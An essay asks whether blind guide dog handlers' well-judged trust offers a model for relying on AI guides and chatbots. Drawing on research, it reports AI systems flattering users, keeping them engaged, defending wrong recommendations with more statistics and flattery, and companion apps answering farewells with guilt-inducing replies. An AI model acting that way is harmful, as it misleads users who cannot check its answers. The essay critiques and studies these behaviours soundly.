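Guide dogs have a legal right to travel on public transport in China, but 冀 reports that no equivalent rules cover robot guide dogs and that it is unclear who would be responsible for an accident.

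### Can a robot refuse a command?

Robots can already stop on their own. Xiaosu tells its user to wait at a red light, and Chuqian's robot brakes for electric bikes. Milo slows down as it nears an obstacle and stops if it gets too close, whatever its navigation software has planned.

Intelligent disobedience also means refusing to move when the handler has judged the road safe and said "forward". Milo can't cross streets. GuideNav proposes that a robot should stop at the kerb and leave the decision to the traveller, who would then have no second check of the kind a dog provides. News reports on the Chinese robots describe them stopping at lights and for obstacles, but not what happens if a user orders one to walk in front of a car. Guide dog schools already test dogs in that situation, using a blindfolded instructor and an electric vehicle, and a robot could take the same test.

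*The Intelligent Disobedience Game* (2026) models a person who gives commands and a machine that can disobey them. In this model, the machine can always prevent harm, and can still reach the goal if a safe path exists. However, the model's hazards never change, while a real road that was clear when the handler said "forward" may not be clear two seconds later.

*Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (2026) uses the example of a robot guide dog whose blind owner tells it to go when it isn't safe to. The paper assumes that the user should be able to override the machine's objection. Many handlers would insist on that, and the New Yorker on the subway platform would need it. But an easy override also lets an impatient user dismiss a correct warning. A robot could reduce this problem by giving its reason, such as "car from the left", so the user knows what to listen for before deciding.

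### Do blind users rely on robots too much?

The studies of robot guides described here don't show whether users stay alert to the robot's mistakes. GuideNav's tests recorded turns, collisions, interventions, effort and usability. A high usability score could come from someone who was ready to catch the robot's mistakes or from someone who had stopped paying attention. Each time a researcher intervened, the robot had failed, but the intervention kept anyone from finding out whether the user would have noticed.

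Measuring trust alone won't prevent users from trusting a robot guide dog too much. *CANINE* (2026) presents an AI coach for visually impaired people who are learning to use one. The AI is instructed to study pictures of the user and grade their trust from "poor" to "excellent". This scale suits a beginner who pulls back from a safe robot, but it has no obvious grade for a user who trusts the robot too much.

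Over-reliance is easier to study with robots than with dogs, because a researcher can program a robot to make the same mistake with 30 different people, such as taking a wrong turn or walking towards a foam barrier. The closed-course test proposed earlier for guide dog teams could be run with robots, and repeating it after several months of use would show whether people had learnt where the robot fails or had stopped checking.

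## Where the comparison between a guide dog and an AI guide fails

Guide dog handlers can love their dogs and still overrule them, so perhaps people could be fond of an AI guide without following it into mistakes. As an argument, this has four premises:

1. Handlers rely on their dogs in a well-calibrated way.
2. They do so despite a strong bond.
3. They can do this because they get quick feedback, the dog behaves consistently, has a narrow task and refuses dangerous commands, both partners have training, and the handler stays responsible for the journey.
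4. Assistive AI has these features, or developers can give it them.

Therefore, companionship with assistive AI need not lead to over-reliance.

This conclusion is only that affection and good judgement can go together, not that they usually will. Even so, it follows only if the features in premise 3 are enough on their own. If handlers also depend on something an AI can't have, such as a body in the same danger as theirs, an AI with all those features might still mislead its users.

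### How well do handlers judge their dogs?

Most of the evidence for premise 1 is what handlers say about themselves. Craigon and colleagues found that handlers lose confidence in a dog that is unpredictable near traffic, but they interviewed only people who currently had a dog. The charity Guide Dogs funded the study, owned the data and approved them for publication, though there is no sign that it hid anything.

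Handlers can also trust a dog too little. One told Craigon and colleagues about a dog that refused to go forward on a main road because a car was indicating. The handler repeated the command, and the dog refused again. The handler was grateful, but a more obedient dog might have gone.

Handlers also learn little from experience about the rarest dangers. If a team reaches ten kerbs a day, and at one kerb in 1,000 a car is coming that the handler can't hear, the team will meet such a car about four times a year. A dog that fails to stop for one in 20 of these cars will fail about once every five and a half years, which may be most of its working life. A dog that fails for one in 100 will probably never fail while it is working, but neither dog's handler could tell from experience which kind they had.

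In support of the premise, handlers take extra care where their dog tends to go wrong, and they send unsuitable dogs back. This shows that many of them adjust to the errors they notice, but not that their trust matches the dog's reliability overall.

### Can affection and good judgement go together?

For premise 2, the argument needs only some people who are closely bonded with their dogs and can still accept that the dogs are failing. Some of the owners in Whelan's interviews, for example, decided to give up their dogs despite feeling guilty about it. Critics can respond that a few handlers refused to accept that an old dog was failing, and that no study has compared closely bonded handlers with others when the dog makes a mistake, but the premise doesn't require every handler to manage this.

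The same is harder to show for a chatbot. A dog shows affection mostly out of harness, and that affection contains no information about traffic. A chatbot can put a compliment and an answer in the same sentence, so the user has to accept one while questioning the other. The attentive robot dog that Manor and colleagues tested also mixed friendliness with guidance, and students trusted it about as much when it was incompetent as when it was competent.

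### Which features matter?

Researchers haven't tested which of the features in premise 3 make handlers good at judging their dogs. Handlers might instead be good at it because most schools accept only people who already travel confidently. If so, an AI describer with all the same features might work well for an experienced traveller but badly for someone who has just lost their sight.

There is good evidence about feedback, but it comes from research on chatbots, not guide dogs. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI assistant. The researchers told some assistants to always argue for the right answer and others to always argue for the wrong one.

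| How often the assistant persuaded people | Always right | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **People learnt the correct answer after each conversation** | 67% | 21% |
| **People got no feedback** | 38% | 48% |

People who got feedback learnt to resist the bad assistant, but those who didn't failed to tell it from the good one. Reliance also tended to start high and fall only when people saw evidence of mistakes.

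The researchers chose difficult questions, which students in an earlier test got right only 47% of the time, so people had little knowledge to check the assistant's answers against. A blind user with two tins that feel alike is in a similar position. But five conversations are few, and an assistant that is always wrong differs from a describer that is usually right. The experiment therefore shows that feedback matters, but it doesn't show how much feedback people need to notice an occasional error.

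Stafford argues in *Language models are persuasive* that if models start producing falsehoods, people will trust them less, which limits how far the models can mislead anyone. The results of Jones and colleagues support this only for people who find out that the answers were false.

### Mistakes that nobody feels

Premise 4 is the weakest, because AI guides differ from dogs in several ways that affect feedback and judgement. The most important difference is that a handler often feels a dog's error at once. If the dog walks too close to a lamp post, the handler's shoulder hits it. A handler quoted in Guide Dogs' *Avoiding guide dog distractions* says that a stranger briefly fussing over her dog could break its concentration and cause her to fall. The fall would be painful, but it would certainly alert her to the mistake.

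Suppose an app reads the date on a carton of cream as 18 March when it is 13 March. The user finishes the cream on the 16th, feels fine and never learns about the error. A panel of 32 experts consulted by the American Foundation for the Blind predicted in 2025 that AI picture descriptions could contain mistakes that aren't obvious to users.

Users can easily notice some AI errors, such as misidentifying a spice jar they can sniff, while handlers can miss some of a dog's errors, such as walking past the right shop. Developers could also provide some of the missing feedback later. An app could save its answers, and a sighted friend could check a sample of them once a month. If the app misreads 5% of handwritten envelopes, a sample of 40 would contain two errors on average, with only about a 13% chance of containing none. The user would learn to be careful with handwriting, but would have to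 show a friend 40 envelopes.

### Habits that change overnight

A dog's habits usually change over months, but a company can change a model in a day or two. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that made ChatGPT noticeably more eager to please. OpenAI finished rolling it out on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later. The company hadn't made a point of announcing the update because it expected the effect to be fairly subtle. It had made five major updates to the same model's personality and helpfulness in just under a year.

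Blind people testing Be My AI had already met this problem in 2023. The Decoder's *OpenAI doesn't want GPT-4 to be used for facial recognition* reported that the app had recently stopped describing people and that OpenAI was blurring faces. Be My Eyes didn't control the model. In *Image to Text AI and Blurred Faces* (2023), it sided with its frustrated users and warned that it might temporarily "break" the app while it looked for a solution.

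A missing face is an obvious change, but if an update made the app slightly worse at reading oven dials, a user who had spent a year learning to trust it with dials would have no warning. An improvement can also make a user's knowledge out of date. Someone who has learnt never to ask about dials may still not ask after the app has become good at reading them.

Dogs sometimes change suddenly too, after a fright or an illness. Developers could do more to warn people about changes to an AI guide, and OpenAI has promised to announce even subtle updates in future. Users could also keep a few items with hard-to-read labels that they already know and photograph them after each update, much as Pilot Dogs tells handlers to practise with a car at a quiet side road. Testing half a dozen items would reveal only a large change, but users could discover it before it caused an accident.

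### A guide that can argue

A guide dog can refuse to move, but it can't talk its handler out of a doubt, as an AI guide can. Suppose a blind man picks up a bottle that his app identifies as aspirin, and the cap feels wrong. He asks about the cap, and the app replies that manufacturers often change their packaging. Because the reply is true and sounds reasonable, he dismisses his doubt and takes the wrong tablets.

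Walsh's *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* describes 72 management consultants who used GPT-4 to decide which of a fictitious company's clothing brands deserved investment. When they questioned its recommendation, it produced more statistics in support. When they pressed further, its replies contained apologies and flattery but kept the same conclusion. The 72 were part of a larger study of 244 consultants, according to Stackpole's *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (2026).

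Downes fairly objects that GPT-4 dates from 2023 and that the business problem may not have had a correct answer, in which case the model could reasonably defend its own. The experiments by Jones and colleagues are stronger evidence because every question had a correct answer. Conversations persuaded people substantially more than a bare statement of the assistant's recommended answer, and flattery was the tactic most closely associated with success.

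A guide dog can't explain why it has stopped, and a handler who can't tell may go on and trip off a kerb. Explanations help when the guide is right but do harm when it is wrong, unless they include something the user can check, such as "there is a step down just ahead of your left foot".

### Who gets hurt

A guide dog that leads its handler in front of a car is also in danger, whereas an app is not harmed when it misreads a 5 mg dose as 50 mg.

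This difference probably matters less than it seems. Human guides share the danger of a flight of stairs and still forget to mention steps, while a barcode scanner, which faces no danger, may identify a packet better than a person or a dog. To trust a guide in the engineers' sense, the user needs to know how often it is right, whatever the reason. But a dog's own fear of cars can make it refuse a command in some situations that nobody specifically trained it for, whereas developers have to build caution into an AI deliberately.

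### One job or every job

A guide dog has one kind of job, but the same chatbot that identifies a tin of soup will also interpret a lease, answer questions about drug interactions and advise on a divorce. Its accuracy with tins is weak evidence of its accuracy with leases. If it gets 99% of 1,000 tins right and 70% of ten leases, its overall accuracy is still 98.7%. A user who remembers it as nearly always right will trust it far too much with the next lease.

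People seem to carry trust over from one question to the next. In another experiment by Jones and colleagues, a record of good advice made an AI assistant more persuasive, and the effect was larger than for human advisers. After the assistant had been right in four conversations, it talked one participant out of a correct answer.

A user also can't depend on the chatbot to sound less sure when a task is too hard for it. Anders Søgaard, quoted by Hildebrandt, says that "the most difficult questions receive the most confident answers". Models that are reliable in English tend to be less consistent in other languages, so a user who switches to Danish may get worse answers that sound just as confident.

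Developers can narrow the task by making separate tools for barcodes, banknotes and printed text. They can also train a describer to refuse questions it can't answer from a photograph. But many people like a general assistant because it will attempt anything.

### A school or a seller

A guide dog comes from an organisation that has tested it and chosen it for a particular person. *An evidence-based decision assistance model for predicting training outcome* (Harvey, Craigon and colleagues, 2017) compared training supervisors' assessments of the behaviour of 1,401 young dogs at five, eight and twelve months with how the dogs later did in training. Handlers get weeks of instruction, and the organisation can take back a dog that guides badly. An AI user usually just downloads an app. One person surveyed by Hanuschock and Silverman asked for tutorial videos, explaining, "We didn't grow up with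 this AI technology."

The company behind the app may also earn more when people use it more. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes how this affected ChatGPT's April 2025 update. In trials, users preferred the new version and were more likely to come back to it daily. OpenAI released it even though the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought it "felt off" because it flattered people and was too eager to keep them talking. That October, the head of ChatGPT told staff that a newer, safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that included a goal of raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company pays attention to whether people return because this shows that ChatGPT is useful.

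Advertising gives the company another reason to want people to use its AI more. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reported that ChatGPT's advertisements were bringing in money at a rate of $1 billion a year. They help pay for a free version, which matters to blind users who can't afford a subscription. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) reports that one system selects the advertisements and another writes the replies. This may keep advertisers from influencing a description of a cereal box, but the company still gains when people have more conversations.

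Some makers of companion apps have gone much further. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) examined 1,200 real farewells across the six most-downloaded companion apps and found that 43% drew manipulative replies, such as attempts to make the user feel guilty. The Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) puts the figure at just over 37% and reports that these tactics sometimes increased users' activity after they said goodbye by up to 14-fold.

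Guide dog schools that are charities depend on donors and benefit from publicity about happy partnerships, but they don't earn more when handlers walk further than they want to. A company that earns money from use of its AI guide has little reason to suggest that a customer check by touch, phone a friend or open a rival's app. It does have some reason to prevent serious errors, which could drive customers away or lead to lawsuits, but it is unlikely to get complaints about mistakes that users don't notice. An organisation of blind people could test AI guides independently for such mistakes and publish the results, though it would have to repeat the tests after every update.

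### What an AI guide does better

An AI guide's clearest advantage is that it can be tested on far more cases than a dog can. A handler who meets four unheard cars a year can't tell a dog that misses one in 20 from a dog that misses one in 100. A laboratory can give an AI describer 10,000 photographs of labels overnight, and the same two error rates would produce about 500 and 100 mistakes. The result applies to everybody who uses that version, whereas testing one dog gives little information about another.

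Such tests detect only the problems their designers look for. The results of OpenAI's standard tests of the April update were generally good, but no test it ran before release specifically tracked sycophancy. Similarly, if blind users' own pictures were often blurred, a test on sharp, well-framed photographs would not measure how well the AI handles them.

An AI guide can also answer questions, but challenging its answer without giving a reason or an alternative is a poor way to check it. *Not One Belief* (2026) found that such challenges made models abandon correct answers but didn't get them to correct wrong ones. Asking again didn't correct wrong answers either. *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) is more encouraging, because models were less likely to accept a user's counterargument when their original answer was right. But a casually assertive objection changed their answers 84.5% of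 the time, and those changes included both corrections and new errors.

GPT-4 kept defending its recommendation to the consultants, while these models changed their answers too easily. In both cases, the reply to "are you sure?" is weak evidence of whether the answer was right. *Challenging the Evaluator* recommends starting a new session and asking the model to evaluate the competing answers. A blind user could send the photograph again, give both readings of the label and ask which one fits, without revealing which came from the AI. Asking about a detail the user can check by touch would be better still.

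### People who can check but don't

Even if blind users learn to rely on AI well, sighted chatbot users may not. A blind person may have no good way to check what an app reads out from a printed letter, while a sighted person who asks a chatbot for a train time can usually look it up in a minute. Yet nearly a third of participants in Yazan and colleagues' experiment never checked an answer on an ordinary website.

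Better checks may therefore help blind users a great deal but do little for sighted people who ignore the checks they already have. Blind users also need descriptions every day and have to live with the errors, which gives them a reason to learn these skills that casual chatbot users lack.

But being able to see doesn't always let people check what an AI tells them. A sighted patient can't tell by looking that a chatbot's medical advice is wrong, and the students in the first experiment by Jones and colleagues could get better at judging the assistant only because the researchers showed them the answers. People who are deaf or hard of hearing have a similar problem with AI captions. In Hanuschock and Silverman's analysis, 13 of 54 such users (24%) said that a caption error had hurt them, compared with 14 of 315 nondisabled users (4%). One caption user got the wrong date for their citizenship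 ceremony.

The methods that blind travellers use should therefore transfer best to sighted people who can't easily check an answer themselves. They can learn which kinds of question the system gets wrong, look for a check that doesn't depend on the same system, and ask a knowledgeable person when the stakes are high. It is unclear whether they would keep up these habits. To find out, researchers could teach the habits to one group of chatbot users, give another group a general warning, and compare how many wrong answers each group accepts a month later.

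### Blindness as a metaphor

Disability scholars might object to the whole comparison. People already call unthinking reliance "blind trust", and an essay about chatbot users and guide dogs could easily turn blind people into symbols of everyone else's ignorance. *Blindness*, an essay in disability studies, describes how blindness has long served as a metaphor for other diminished capacities. Gulf Coast's *Slow Twilight, Burning Darkness* cites a 1947 play by Antonio Buero Vallejo, in which a school for blind children stands for Spaniards who passively accepted Franco's dictatorship.

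The poet Kathi Wolfe, quoted in Jacket2's *How to witness without seeing*, complains of poems that use blindness to mean "spiritual ignorance, unthinking faith, or moral failings". In *Blindness and Crip Culture, Two Ships, Different Maps?*, Kuusisto (2013) similarly complains that theorists usually treat blindness as the embodiment of alienation.

The metaphor is insulting and inaccurate. A handler who listens for the surge of traffic, waits for the dog to move and listens again when it refuses isn't trusting unthinkingly. Knowing when to follow someone else is real knowledge. People can be good or bad at it, teach it and disagree about it, as the travel instructors Chamberlain and Jernigan disagreed about taking a sighted person's arm. Mary Bunch, writing about Horak's paintings, argues for an account of blind perception that emphasises relationships and challenges the idea that knowing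 something means mastering it. On that view, using a guide well is itself a way of knowing about the world.

This reply answers the objection only if the comparison treats blind people as experts, and that treatment can go too far. In the story of Oedipus, the blind prophet Tiresias knows what the sighted king does not, but the wise blind seer is as much a symbol as the ignorant blind person. Blind people also make mistakes about their guides, and a first-time handler may be no better at judging a dog than a sighted beginner is at judging a chatbot. Writers who draw on blind people's experience should include those mistakes, and researchers who learn from it should also make something blind people want, such as an AI describer that is easier to check.

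### What remains of the argument

All four premises need to be weaker than they were at the start:

1. Many handlers adjust how far they rely on a dog when they notice its errors. Nobody has shown that they judge rare dangers well.
2. A strong bond doesn't prevent this, at least for some handlers. It may be harder to keep affection and judgement apart when the same voice supplies both comfort and answers.
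3. Feedback helps people to calibrate. The other features probably help too, but researchers haven't tested them separately, and handlers' earlier experience may explain part of their skill.
4. Developers can give AI guides some of these features for some tasks. General chatbots mostly lack them now, and companies that profit from use have mixed reasons to add them.

A person could become fond of an AI guide and still use it well if it had a limited set of tasks, its errors were discovered, and its maker announced changes and made it easy to check answers elsewhere. A barcode reader with a pleasant voice already comes close to meeting these conditions. A companion chatbot does not meet them if it also reads medicine labels, changes without notice and earns more when its user keeps using it. The good judgement of guide dog handlers is little reason to think that such a chatbot's users will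 be safe.
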